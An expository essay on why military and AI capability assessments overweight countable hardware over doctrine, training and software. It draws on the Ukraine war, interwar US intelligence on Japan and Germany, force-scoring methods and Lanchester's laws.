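# Why capability assessments overweight visible hardware over software and doctrine

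## What a capability assessment measures and what it leaves out

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, published comparisons listed 1,857 combat aircraft for Russia and 160 for Ukraine, and 900,000 active-duty troops for Russia and 209,000 for Ukraine. Russia massed about 175,000 troops on the border but did not win quickly. Its air force also failed to gain air superiority over a much smaller and less advanced opponent, as the US research organisation CNA described in *Lessons from Ukraine about Russian Combat Air Strengths and Limitations* (2023).

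A capability assessment is a judgement of what an army, a state, a company or an AI system could do in a stated situation. Intelligence agencies, defence ministries and think tanks write them, and AI developers and government institutes now write them for AI models. Governments rely on them when they set defence budgets, decide whether to arm an ally, or regulate AI developers. Critics in military history, and more recently in AI policy, argue that assessors start from hardware, meaning physical things they can count, such as tanks, aircraft and computer chips. These critics say assessors give too little weight to software, training, organisation and doctrine, which is an organisation's settled way of using its means.

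### Capability, intention and warning

A capability assessment covers what the other side could do. An estimate of intention covers what that side's leaders want or plan to do, and warning covers whether and when an attack is coming. The 2009 US military dictionary, quoted in SEBoK's *Capability (glossary)*, defines a capability as the ability to execute a specified course of action and adds that an intention may or may not accompany it.

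Analysts can judge an adversary's intentions well and its capabilities badly, or the reverse. Western intelligence agencies detected signs of a possible Russian attack from late 2021 and published their conclusions. What the two armies could do was the surprise, as the historian Hew Strachan wrote in his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a study of the failed forecasts for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles but was surprised that Moscow dared to ship them to Cuba, as Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) point out in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, revealed a misjudgment of capability, because American intelligence had not expected a Soviet bomb for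 another five years or more.

The distinction between capabilities and intentions matters because mistakes about each have different remedies. A spy in the Kremlin might have reported Vladimir Putin's plans exactly without knowing how well a Russian brigade could coordinate its artillery and tanks. In practice people blur the two. Millett, Murray and Watman (1987), in *The Effectiveness of Military Organizations*, observe that armed forces usually argue for money by assessing a rival's capabilities and then extrapolating to its possible intentions. Overcounting a rival's weapons can therefore lead them to overestimate the threat it poses.

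The definition specifies a "stated situation" because an army's strength depends on its task, where it fights and whom it fights. In *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a RAND study for the US Army, Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000) noted that China then had the largest armed forces in the world but could not project significant power beyond its borders.

### Means multiplied by use

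Official definitions of capability cover more than equipment. The US Department of Defense defines it as the ability to achieve a desired effect through "combinations of means and ways". The British Ministry of Defence went further in 2004, asking for capabilities "expressed in non-equipment based operational terms", according to definitions collected by SEBoK. Millett and his colleagues wrote for the Pentagon office directed by Andrew Marshall, who had long criticised estimates based on equipment counts. They define military effectiveness as "the process by which armed forces convert resources into fighting power".

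A rough formula captures the idea:

capability = means × use

Multiplication fits better than addition because each factor limits what the other can contribute. If one army has 1,000 tanks and gets 30 per cent of their potential out of them, and another has 400 and gets 90 per cent, the products are 300 and 360, so the smaller army is stronger. A further hundred tanks would add 30 to the first army's total and 90 to the second's. An army with no tanks gets nothing from its skill in using them, so the formula also contradicts the view that spirit can replace equipment.

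Hardware and troops in place belong on the side of means, and software, organisation and doctrine on the side of use. Software fits a little less neatly, since an army can also buy and own a targeting program, but it determines what given hardware can do. Organisation covers who commands whom, how supplies move and how units train together. Tellis and colleagues call this side of the formula "conversion capability" and describe doctrine, training and organisation as the glue that binds raw resources into units able to fight. The visible result in battle is force employment, the way troops and weapons are used.

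A capability assessment needs to separate written doctrine, which is what the manuals prescribe, from practised doctrine, which is what units do. NATO defines doctrine as "authoritative" but says that it "requires judgement in application", which leaves considerable room for the two to differ. For *What we disagree about when we disagree about doctrine* (2023), a serving officer followed a multinational NATO division headquarters through a year's training cycle and interviewed 33 commanders, staff officers and doctrine writers elsewhere. He recorded no instance of a staff officer consulting written doctrine. Standard operating procedures governed the daily work, and officers from different countries understood identical manuals differently. One general told him that a battalion commander must be ready to attack through a forest in single file if the situation requires it, but had never seen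 a commander give such an order because exercises follow scripts that do not allow it. The officer observed only one headquarters, in peacetime, and cautions that a headquarters in combat might behave differently.

Even doctrine that an army has practised in exercises can mislead outside analysts. A June commentary from CNAS (2022), another Washington think tank, reported specialists' view that Russia's initial war plan did not match its doctrine, exercises or past operations, and had no single commander. An analyst who knew Russian doctrine and exercises thoroughly could still have forecast the wrong campaign. Paying more attention to doctrine is therefore of limited use unless the analyst can also judge whether leaders will let the army fight as it has trained.

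The formula can guide thinking but can't be calculated, because nobody has a unit for use. Millett and his colleagues say that so many disparate elements can't be calculated precisely. They assess effectiveness separately at the political, strategic, operational and tactical levels, because what helps at one level can hurt at another. They suggest that American troops in Vietnam might have fought better tactically by closing with the enemy instead of relying on firepower, but the resulting casualties would have reduced support at home. The two factors also aren't independent, since soldiers learn to fight with the equipment they have.

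### Precision and validity

A proxy is something analysts measure in place of what they want to know. Its validity is how closely the two move together, which is separate from its precision, or how finely and consistently it can be measured. A tank count can be accurate to within a few per cent and still be a weak proxy for combat power.

The formula shows when the proxy works. For two armies A and B:

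capability of A ÷ capability of B = (means of A ÷ means of B) × (use by A ÷ use by B)

The ratio of tanks equals the ratio of capability only if both sides use their tanks about equally well. That is a fair assumption when an analyst compares an army with itself a year earlier, or two allies who train together. It is a guess when the analyst compares rivals with different habits, and readers who see only the tank ratio can't tell that a guess was made.

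Counting equipment more accurately does little to improve an assessment when the analyst is unsure how well the army can use it. Suppose an analyst knows that an army has 1,000 tanks, give or take 3 per cent, but can say only that it gets between 30 and 90 per cent of their potential. The estimate then runs from the equivalent of 291 fully effective tanks to 927. A perfect tank count would narrow that range only slightly, to between 300 and 900, while a modest improvement in knowledge of how the army trains would narrow it much more.

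Tellis and colleagues also argue that a single measure, such as the number of troops or tanks, accounts for only a small part of the variation in military effectiveness. Israel's small forces, for example, defeated larger opponents in the 1960s and 1970s. Counting is still useful in their view, because mass matters in many kinds of fighting and an inventory shows what harm a country could do.

A count can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing, as it did in Ukraine. Russia's 900,000 active troops outnumbered Ukraine's 209,000 by 4.3 to 1. Counting only the 175,000 Russian troops on the border reduces the ratio to 0.8 to 1, and Strachan thought such a force insufficient for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. (Ukraine could not put its whole army at the front either, so the true ratio at any given place was different again.) The aircraft count left out whether Russia could suppress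 Ukraine's ground-based air defences. *Four Years On*, an assessment by the London defence institute RUSI, found that Russia did not complete a campaign to do so, which left most of its fighter force unable to affect the ground war meaningfully. But it also credits Russian fighters and air defences with limiting what Ukraine's older aircraft could do near the front. Russia's hardware therefore had some effect, but far less than a count of 1,857 aircraft to 160 suggested.

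Strachan does not object to starting from numbers, which at least allow some exactness. But he argues that this exactness lets them dominate and overshadow will, morale and intent.

### The terms for AI

Developers train an AI model by running a program on thousands of chips to process large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. It is a total, not a speed. For example, 20,000 chips, each running at 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for sixty days, perform about 10²⁶ FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute thanks to better methods. If a new method reaches the same test score with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled. A scaffold is the set of tools, prompts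 and control code around a trained model that lets it act on longer tasks, for instance by searching files, running programs and checking the results.

Compute is one of the means of AI capability, while algorithmic efficiency and scaffolds concern how those means are used. Compute is easier to measure, which is one reason some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report, as quoted in *AI Safety* (2026), also found that capability gains increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training.

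*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years compute grew by a factor of ten million, while better algorithms contributed a gain of more than ten thousand. Someone who tracked compute alone would have followed the larger factor but missed the gain from algorithms. The paper also argues that much of the gain in efficiency depends on scale, so developers need ever more compute to obtain it. In AI, as in armies, hardware and how well it is used are not independent, and in this case the dependence strengthens the argument for counting hardware.

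### Postmortems as evidence

Much of what is known about such errors comes from postmortems, which are inquiries into what the analysts behind a failed assessment knew, what they concluded and why. In a recent example, Cohen and O'Brien assembled a database of 181 pieces of research and analysis, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major media, and sorted them by what each said about the Russian military, the Ukrainian military and the likely course of a war. They discussed the results in three workshops with intelligence analysts, historians and former officials. They used only unclassified material, and inferred from press reports and congressional testimony that the intelligence agencies had made comparable errors. They were also not neutral on the question. By April 2022, *Start with the Political* (2022), published in War on the Rocks, was already naming them as the most prominent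 voices calling for analysts to account for their mistakes.

Any postmortem is subject to selection bias, because hardly anyone commissions an inquiry into an assessment that proved right. In a hypothetical set of 100 assessments, 80 rest mainly on equipment counts. Twenty of the 100 fail, and 16 of those failures rest on counts. An investigator who reads only the failures will find that 80 per cent of them relied on counts and may well blame the counting. But 64 of the 80 successes, also 80 per cent, relied on counts too, so the method made no difference. Langan Riekhof and Lin draw their list of conditions that contribute to surprise, including distracted decision-makers and barriers between agencies, from reviews of surprises. Both conditions are presumably also common in years when nothing surprising happens.

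Hindsight also distorts judgments of past assessments. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts in Vietnam detected a Communist build-up but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. Someone reading the files today knows which reports mattered, but the analysts had to pick them out from all the others they received, and much wartime information is contradictory or false.

Outcomes are also a noisy measure of capability. Millett and his colleagues argue that the Finns in the Winter War of 1939–40 and the Germans on the Eastern Front fought more effectively at the operational level than the Soviet forces that beat them. The verdict on a forecast can also depend on when it is judged. Strachan concedes that some predictions from before February 2022 looked sounder by 2024, as the war went on. *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National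 Interest, 2024), a reply to the CSIS study, rests on the general point that wars are inherently hard to predict. That fairly excuses analysts for being wrong, but it is a poor defence of their certainty, which is a large part of what Cohen and O'Brien object to. If wars are so hard to predict, that certainty was already a mistake when the analysts wrote.

Postmortems are therefore better evidence of how analysts reasoned than of how often that reasoning fails. They are most useful where they quote what people wrote before the event, because those documents show how analysts reached their assessment.

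### Four steps

A capability assessment has roughly four steps, and hardware can gain weight at each. Analysts first collect information, and a satellite can photograph an army's tanks but not how its commanders make decisions. They then turn this information into an estimate of strength, often by scoring and adding up equipment. Next they fill the gaps, sometimes by mirror-imaging, which means assuming that the other side thinks and acts as their own does. Finally, they circulate drafts among colleagues, agencies and allied governments to reach agreement. Many of these reviewers have read the same tables and trust the same experts, so an error they all share can look like independent confirmation.

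## What intelligence collection can and cannot see

Intelligence collection favours equipment even before analysts make any judgements. A warship spends two or three years under construction in a dockyard, so an observer who misses it in March can see it in June. Several people can measure its length and outline from the same photograph and check each other's answers. The government often pays for it out of a published budget. Data centres are easy to find for similar reasons. A report on a new ship is also easy to record, because intelligence agencies keep tables with a row for each class of ship and columns for its guns, tonnage and speed.

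How a force fights leaves fewer traces than its equipment does. A navy's way of attacking at night, for example, consists of the training and habits of several thousand sailors. Outsiders may watch part of an exercise, read a manual, or talk to an indiscreet officer. But an exercise lasts only a few days, a manual may describe practices nobody follows, and the officer may be wrong or lying. Combat provides the best evidence, but too late for a forecast. Methods can also change without any change that a camera could record.

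Before satellites, Washington relied heavily on attachés, officers at its embassies who reported openly on the host country's forces. Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, a thesis that draws on American archives, found that by 1927 the naval attaché in Tokyo had the characteristics of Japan's first three aircraft carriers right, except for the speed of two of them. The Americans did not know how the Japanese navy would use the carriers, mainly because its officers had not decided. Some wanted them to support the battleships and others wanted them to attack on their own. The navy did not combine its carrier divisions into the First Air Fleet until April 1941. That left American observers, who had studied the ships for well over a decade, eight months to discover the new way of using them before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

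The German army developed its new methods before it had the equipment. *Unleashing the Blitzkrieg*, a thesis on the army between the wars, traces the methods of 1940 to the years 1919 to 1933, when the army had no access to modern weapons. A foreign officer who counted its tanks in those years would have found almost none, because the important change was in its methods.

Even an observer who sees a new method may not recognise it. In 1939 the American assistant naval attaché for air watched Japanese fighters take off at night and reported a "perfect" but "very open" formation. Japanese pilots had deliberately spread out after fighting in China, so that each could manoeuvre freely. Pyke reads the attaché's comment as implying that the pilots could not fly closer together. Telling a reform from a weakness requires a specialist, unlike counting a squadron's aircraft. The US Army never sent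 an assistant attaché for air to Japan, and left an infantry or artillery officer to report on the two Japanese air services.

The agencies' own demands tilted collection further towards equipment. Koch writes in *The Role of US Army Military Attaches Between the World Wars*, an article for the CIA's journal, that the Army's Military Intelligence Division wanted quantifiable information and did not expect attachés to analyse it. He describes their reports on the size of a motorised rifle regiment or the specifications of a new 105-mm cannon as surprisingly accurate, but says reports on speculative matters could be wildly wrong. His example of an error is a 1934 prediction from Berlin that the monarchy was about to return under Erich Ludendorff. That is a political forecast, so it is weak evidence of how well attachés understood doctrine, which was also on the Army's list of things to collect.

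### Nine cases between the wars

*Uncovering Ways of War* (Mahnken, 2002) tests these difficulties against the historical record by examining how well US Army and Navy intelligence understood innovations in the Japanese, German and British armed forces between 1918 and 1941. The United States was well placed to collect this intelligence because it apparently had the most extensive attaché system of any great power, according to one reviewer of the book.

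From nine cases Mahnken draws three patterns, which Forest (2003), in *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years*, sets out in a review for historians:

- Agencies were more inclined to monitor established weapons than to search for new ones.
- They paid more attention to small changes in weapons that had proved their value in war than to technology and doctrine that nobody had yet used in combat.
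- They recognised innovation more easily in areas that their own services were exploring than in areas those services had ignored or rejected.

The preference for established and proven weapons delays recognition of innovation. *Innovating for Great Power Competition*, a later study of the Cold War by Mahnken, Montgomery and Hacker, divides military innovation into speculation, experimentation and implementation. Speculation produces articles and arguments, and experimentation produces trials and odd-looking exercises. Large numbers of weapons usually appear only with implementation, so an agency that waits for weapons it can list in its tables tends to notice an innovation late.

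Observers also tend to recognise foreign developments that resemble what their own service is doing. This is a different problem because it depends on what the observer knows, and it affects assessments of equipment as much as doctrine. Mahnken's nine cases, like postmortems, are better evidence of how these problems arise than of how often they do. Japan is the most detailed case.

### Japan: failures to collect and failures to believe

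In the 1920s American officers learned a great deal about the Japanese navy by asking. The navy ministry fully answered letters about aircraft numbers, and engineers at the Sasebo dockyard explained the boilers of new destroyers to visitors. Inspections became far less informative in the mid-1930s, as Japan left the naval arms treaties, and secrecy tightened again after the war in China began in 1937. Even so, an American list of the Japanese fleet that year, compiled only from naval budgets, was almost entirely correct.

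Equipment can be hidden, but hiding the two *Yamato*-class battleships, the largest ever built, took the Japanese navy an enormous effort. It disguised their cost in the budget as spending on fictitious destroyers. It fenced off one building site, hung large curtains around the other, and put up a two-storey warehouse to block the view from the American consulate in Nagasaki. A British officer still estimated, from the welding lights that shone through the screens, that one hull was more than 720 feet long; the true figure was 839. But as late as December 1944 the US Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI) credited *Yamato* with 16-inch guns and a displacement of 45,000 tons, when it had 18.1-inch guns and displaced 64,000 tons.

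Many other surprises of 1941 and 1942 happened instead because readers in Washington had rejected reports of the innovations or done little with them. The table separates the two kinds of failure, using Pyke's evidence and, for the oxygen torpedo, *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* by Cox (2017), the director of the US Navy's history office.

| Japanese innovation | What American officers had before the war | What failed |
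|---|---|---|
| *Yamato*-class battleships | Rumours, and estimates that put the guns at 16 inches | Collection |
| Massed use of aircraft carriers | A few distant views of landings | Collection, since Japan settled its doctrine only in 1941 |
| Reloading torpedo tubes during a battle | A 1940 report of three torpedoes for every tube, but none of reloading in combat | Both: nobody reported the method, and Washington ignored the spare torpedoes |
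| 24-inch torpedoes | Numerous reports, which the attaché could not verify but urged Washington to take seriously | Mostly belief: ONI accepted the size only in 1943 |
| Oxygen-fuelled torpedo | Information from a volunteer source in 1940 | Belief |
| 8-inch guns on the *Mogami*-class cruisers | A 1940 report after sightings of two ships with the new guns | Belief |
| Night torpedo attacks | Repeated reports of intensive training from 1934 | Belief at first, then action: American tactics barely changed |
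| Zero fighter | An inspection from the cockpit in January 1941 | Belief |

The oxygen torpedo is the clearest example of experts rejecting good information. The Japanese Type 93 burned its fuel with compressed oxygen instead of the usual compressed air, which let it travel up to 22 nautical miles at 35 knots and leave almost no visible wake. When American officers visited Japan's main torpedo school in 1937, their hosts denied working on such a weapon, and the visitors believed them. In 1940 a Japanese volunteer told the naval attaché in Tokyo about the torpedo. ONI passed the information to the Bureau of Ordnance, the office responsible for the navy's weapons, and described the source as "impeccable". The bureau dismissed the report because its experts did not think Japan could have a more advanced torpedo than theirs and considered compressed oxygen too dangerous to use.

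That last judgement came from experience, since the American and British navies had both experimented with oxygen torpedoes and essentially given them up. This fits Mahnken's finding about areas that one's own service has rejected, because the people best qualified to assess the report already had reasons to think the idea wouldn't work. A less expert reader might have taken the report more seriously, but would presumably have believed more false reports too.

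Seven American cruisers and nine destroyers fell victim to the Type 93, by Cox's count, and more than 3,100 American sailors died. Even combat did not quickly reveal the cause. American pilots soon learned what the Zero could do by fighting it, but crews at sea often never saw the ship that had fired on them, and some blamed a submarine. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Solomons Campaign* (2009) attributes tactical errors throughout almost the entire campaign to ignorance of the torpedo's range. The navy learned what the torpedo could do only when it recovered intact examples in 1943.

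The Japanese Zero fighter complicates the view that analysts simply overweight hardware. Japan had used it in China, and an American officer sat in one at a public exhibition and reported its weight, engine power and wing alloy. Some readers accused him of underestimating the weight and overestimating the speed. American engineers could not understand why anyone would build so light a fighter. Much of the reason was that Japan struggled to manufacture powerful engines, a weakness American reports had described correctly for years. The designer therefore saved weight by leaving out armour for the pilot and self-sealing fuel tanks.

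The doubts about the Zero rested on a conviction that Japan could only copy. This had been fair in the 1920s, when the Japanese air services bought and imitated foreign aircraft, but the conviction persisted after it stopped being true. Pyke found reports that assigned European ancestors even to aircraft that did not exist, including a twin-engine version of the Zero that Japan had supposedly derived from a Dutch Fokker. In 1940 the military attaché in China sent home accurate test results for a captured Japanese torpedo bomber, then the best carrier-based attack aircraft in the world. Nobody who wrote or read the reports concluded that Japan could now design its own aircraft.

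Japanese night attacks are an awkward case for the view that intelligence can see hardware but not doctrine, because American observers did see how the Japanese trained for them. In 1934 the naval attaché reported how much time the Japanese fleet spent at sea at night practising torpedo attacks. A reader put a question mark beside his conclusion that this probably gave the Japanese confidence to carry out such attacks. By 1937 readers in Washington were heavily underlining such reports, yet none of the US Navy's exercises between the wars drilled its light forces to fight enemy light forces at night. The Americans had cut back realistic night training after seven destroyers ran aground in 1923. Officers who rarely practised night fighting had little basis for judging how good the Japanese might be at it.

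American equipment did not make up for the difference in training. According to *Asymmetric Warfare at Sea* (Mahnken, 2011), the US Navy lost all but one of the major engagements around Guadalcanal from August 1942 to February 1943, despite having widespread radar and an overall technological advantage. In the first, at Savo Island, Japanese ships sank four Allied heavy cruisers in one night and killed 1,023 people.

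Older histories attribute misjudgments of Japanese military power mainly to racism. Pyke argues that secrecy was the main cause, because it deprived analysts of evidence and left them with old assumptions, including some about national character. Reports from the 1920s, when Japan was more open, were accurate, which supports his argument. But secrecy cannot directly explain why experts rejected the reports that did get through on the *Mogami* guns or the oxygen torpedo. It probably contributed indirectly, because when good reports are rare, each looks like an outlier, and a reader with strong expectations can easily discard it.

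Intelligence services could also be too quick to believe reports of familiar kinds of equipment. Before the war, several supposedly reliable reports described new Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns, which did not exist even as a design. One British report likened them to Germany's well-known "pocket battleships". The United States ordered six large cruisers to counter them, and when Japan learned of this, it ordered large cruisers of its own.

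Visibility explains only part of the bias. Analysts gave most weight to what they could see and already understood, which usually meant familiar weapons. They could underrate an unfamiliar weapon as badly as an unfamiliar doctrine. Where evidence was missing, they often assumed that a foreign military resembled their own (mirror-imaging), but on carriers they assumed that Japan was worse than the United States.

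### Germany: good access and remaining blind spots

American officers in Berlin could often learn about German methods from the people who used them. The British attaché Kenneth Strong recalled that German officers routinely volunteered secrets about rearmament because they thought another war with Britain would ruin Germany. Truman Smith, who became the American military attaché in 1935, had orders to report on "new weapons and new battle tactics", according to Spartacus Educational's *Truman Smith*. He had received only two weeks of training, most of it superficial. A wartime American handbook, *German Military Training*, drew mainly on observers who had watched the army at close range, and also on German manuals and military journals.

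With this access, American intelligence followed German armoured warfare fairly well, and its findings helped shape the doctrine and organisation of American tank forces. Tanks met all of Mahnken's conditions for recognition because they had already appeared in the First World War and the US Army was developing its own. Germany's ballistic and cruise missiles met none of these conditions, and American intelligence had little success understanding them.

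It also failed to gain a thorough understanding of German air doctrine. This is harder to explain, because the US Army was thinking hard about air power too, and Smith had even arranged for the aviator Charles Lindbergh to visit German aircraft factories and air units. American airmen were concentrating on long-range bombing, so they may have had less reason to study how German aircraft supported troops on the ground, and access to factories would not have corrected that.

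### Better than its reputation

In *Uncovering Ways of War*, Mahnken concludes that American military intelligence achieved a number of successes before the Second World War with little money and few people, although historians had commonly described it as "ineffective and inept", in the words of a review of the book. It missed some innovations completely and collected accurate information on others without grasping their significance, but it also obtained some of Germany's most closely held military secrets.

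Pyke goes further in the case of Japan. American reports were consistently accurate about its shortages of raw materials, machine tools and skilled labour, and concluded that it could not win a long war. He argues that these judgements mattered more than the mistakes about torpedoes and aircraft, because the United States planned to fight a long war. The evidence on production and supply was largely countable, so counting helped the Americans judge who would eventually win, but it was a poor guide to what would happen in a night battle in 1942.

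It is less clear whether anyone used the intelligence. Koch found no evidence that attachés' reports influenced American weapons development or strategic planning, and most of the reports were forgotten in the files. Mahnken found some influence on tank forces and on landing craft, whose design benefited from observation of Japanese landings in China. They may disagree partly because Koch writes only about Army attachés, while Mahnken covers both services. Mahnken's specific examples show that some intelligence reached designers, but they do not show how much.

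## How counts of equipment become estimates of strength

A naval attaché can report how many heavy cruisers a fleet has, but the minister who reads the report wants to know whether that fleet would win a battle. In the RAND paper *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Andrew Marshall (1966) found very few good methods for getting from the count to the forecast. He wrote that most attempts to measure military power were "mere tabulations of forces of various sorts". He called this an evasion of the problem, because a list of weapons doesn't show how one country's forces would fare against another's.

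Marshall thought that an army's strength depends on whom it fights and where. He could not see what officials meant when they said that American forces were more powerful in 1966 than in 1960, since other countries had been arming too. Equipment lists also leave out distance, bases and supply. As a better approach, he described an attempt to map where in Asia the United States and China could each support a given number of units with existing transport. The line where the two countries were equal lay far inside the continent, even near India's northern borders, contrary to what many people assumed.

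He also doubted that military power is transitive. If army A would beat B, and B would beat C, A would not necessarily beat C, since C may be good at the kind of fighting that A does badly. This is a problem for any method that gives each army a single score, because scores of 90, 70 and 50 for A, B and C always rank A above C.

Calculations that went beyond lists had a different fault. To compute the result of a battle, analysts had to assume that both sides handled their forces equally well, which Marshall thought unlikely given the history of war. He wanted estimates that allowed for "the usual amount of human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning".

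Without such estimates, people assumed that equal forces meant equal power. Marshall saw this habit in procurement, where a country tended to answer an opponent's new bombers with more bombers of its own instead of better air defences. He also saw it in arms control. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, the Western delegations worried about missiles and long-range bombers, while the Soviet side worried about ground forces. The two sides could have agreed to let each inspect the forces it feared, but the West never proposed this. Marshall attributed that to a fixed idea that both sides must accept identical terms. He thought military planners liked to match the enemy weapon for weapon because it spared them a very uncertain calculation, and in peacetime they were busy protecting their budgets and officer corps anyway.

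### Tables and the three-to-one rule

The simplest method is to list the two sides' forces next to each other. Marshall's example was the annual survey by the Institute for Strategic Studies in London, now known as *The Military Balance*. For each country it gave the population, length of military service, size of the armed forces and defence budget, then the main units and some indication of how modern their equipment was. It also gave totals for the two Cold War alliances. Marshall called these publications very useful, and noted that they left any judgement about the balance of power to the reader. Readers of similar tables before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine also had to make that judgement themselves.

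Comparing the number of divisions on each side can mislead, because divisions differ in size. A Cold War American armoured division had considerably more soldiers than a Soviet tank division. Analysts can fix this by counting soldiers or tanks instead.

Military planners have a rule of thumb for going further, which is that an attacker needs a local advantage of three to one. The US Army's 2014 staff manual has officers make a rough estimate of the ratio of forces two levels below their own, compare strengths and weaknesses, and consult a table of "minimum historical planning ratios". It also warns them not to rely on such ratios alone. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* argues that neither the rule nor the table has a clear historical origin or any empirical support. It is not even clear whether the ratios refer to troops, firepower or combat power. (The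 institute, which grew out of the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy, has a combat model of its own, so it isn't a disinterested critic.)

A former officer who commented on the article recalled that staffs compared tanks with tanks and infantry vehicles with infantry vehicles, checked whether the ratio reached three to one, "and then guessed". They always judged their own plan feasible, because nobody would recommend an infeasible one. He never compared the predictions with what happened afterwards, and regretted it only after leaving the army. One officer's memory proves little about the army as a whole, but it suggests how a rule can stay in use for decades without being tested.

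The word "local" also matters. Suppose two armies of twelve divisions each face each other across six sectors, and the defender puts two divisions in each sector. The attacker can mass six divisions in one sector and spread the other six over the rest. It then outnumbers the defender three to one in that sector, though the armies are equal overall. Whether this works depends on how fast the attacker can move, whether the defender notices, and how quickly the defender's reserves arrive, none of which the totals measure.

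### Scores for weapons

A simple tank count leaves out doctrine, differences between tanks, and an army's guns, missiles and infantry. In the early 1970s the US Army's analysis agency developed a method for combining different kinds of weapons into one score for each unit, called Weighted Equipment Indices/Weighted Unit Values (WEI/WUV). Analysts gave each weapon an index relative to a standard weapon of its type, multiplied the index by the number of those weapons and by a weight for the whole category, and added up the results.

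Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two divisions even when their equipment stays the same. In a made-up case, Division X has 300 tanks and 100 guns, all with an index of 1. Division Y has 200 better tanks, with an index of 1.3, and 200 slightly worse guns, with an index of 0.9. With a weight of 60 for tanks and 40 for guns, X scores 22,000 and Y scores 22,800. If the analyst changes the weights to 70 and 30, X scores 24,000 and Y scores 23,600.

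The Defense Department adopted WEI/WUV widely but gradually dropped it for official use because it was so subjective, according to the Dupuy Institute. The scores remained in staff college workbooks and spreadsheets until the early 2000s. In 2012 the college produced a spreadsheet called the Correlation of Forces calculator, with new firepower scores and the old three-to-one tables. It also contained a table for predicting losses from the ratio of forces, although the institute says historical research has found no correlation between the two.

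Some analysts tried to get rid of the subjective weights. One approach, used in the Pentagon's TACWAR model of theatre war, scores a weapon by the value of the enemy weapons it can destroy in a given time, and scores those weapons the same way. According to an abstract on force scoring posted by the Dupuy Institute, such scores should not be expected to yield valid casualty estimates when combined with historical loss curves. The method removes some arbitrary choices, but someone still has to supply the rates at which weapons destroy each other, and those rates depend on how crews shoot, move and hide.

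### Lanchester's equations

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out during the First World War how numbers and effectiveness might combine in battle. Let A and B be the numbers of tanks on each side. Let α be the rate at which one of A's tanks destroys B's tanks, and β the rate at which one of B's tanks destroys A's. If every tank can fire at any enemy tank, and its crew switches to a new target after each kill, then each side loses tanks in proportion to the number of tanks firing at it:

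dA/dt = −βB  and  dB/dt = −αA

Multiplying the left equation by αA and the right one by βB makes both right-hand sides equal to −αβAB. Subtracting one from the other and integrating over time then gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

αA² − βB² = constant

In Lanchester's square law, αA² − βB² stays constant during a battle, where A and B are the two sides' tank counts and α and β are the rates at which one tank on each side destroys enemy tanks. If the constant is positive, side A still has tanks when B has none. The law squares the number of tanks but not their effectiveness, because an extra tank both adds fire and gives the enemy one more target to destroy.

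The result changes if tanks can't all fire at once, as when they meet one by one in a narrow pass, or if crews fire blindly into an area. In the second situation, thinning out the targets also reduces the number of hits. Losses then depend on the product of the two numbers:

dA/dt = −βAB  and  dB/dt = −αAB

Here αA − βB stays constant, which is Lanchester's linear law. It matches the rough formula capability = means × use, while under the square law capability is use times the square of means.

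The difference is large. Suppose that A has 1,000 tanks and B has 500, and they fight until one side has none left.

| Effectiveness of each B tank, with A's at 1 | Outcome under the square law | Outcome under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wins with 866 left | A wins with 500 left |
| 2 | A wins with 707 left | Both sides lose everything |
| 3 | A wins with 500 left | B wins with 167 left |
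| 4 | Both sides lose everything | B wins with 250 left |
| 5 | B wins with 224 left | B wins with 300 left |

A side with half as many tanks as its enemy therefore needs four times the effectiveness per tank to break even under the square law, but only twice under the linear law. If B has half as many tanks as A but crews three times as effective, an analyst using the square law will forecast a clear victory for A, and one using the linear law will forecast a victory for B. The analysts can agree completely about both armies' equipment and skill and still reach opposite forecasts, because the choice of equation determines how much skill counts relative to numbers.

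The square law can reverse a comparison. Under the linear law, which multiplies numbers by quality, 400 tanks used at 90 per cent of their potential beat 1,000 used at 30 per cent. Under the square law, the larger army wins with about 720 tanks left. The three-to-one rule, by which a defender can just hold against three times its numbers, implies that each defending tank is worth three attacking tanks under the linear law and nine under the square law.

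Which law applies depends partly on doctrine. A commander can try to bring the whole force to bear on one part of the enemy's, so that numbers count fully, or fight where the larger side can't use all its tanks. Suppose B's 500 tanks are twice as effective as A's and the square law holds. Against all 1,000 of A's tanks together, B loses. But if B can fight two groups of 500 one after the other, it destroys the first with about 354 tanks left, just enough to fight the second to a draw. Dividing the enemy helps B as much as doubling the effectiveness of its tanks again would.

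Doctrine and training also sit inside α and β. The former officer who commented on the Dupuy Institute's article showed how, with a calculation he had used as a company commander. His 14 tanks could each fire six shots a minute. He assumed that 90 per cent would hit and that 80 per cent of hits would destroy the target, and he expected the enemy to be visible for five minutes. That gives

14 × 6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 ≈ 302

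possible kills against a battalion with about 100 targets. An engineer can supply the rate of fire, but the share of hits depends on training, and the officer thought his figure probably too generous. The five minutes depend on both armies' tactics and on the ground. If the enemy used cover well enough to be visible for only one minute, the answer would fall to about 60, too few to stop the battalion.

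In peacetime, nobody can observe α and β under combat conditions. Gunnery ranges give a rough upper limit for one's own crews, and analysts know only fragments of the doctrine an opponent practises. In 1991, after American analysts had been running computer models of combat for decades, there were still no reliable empirical methods for measuring troop quality.

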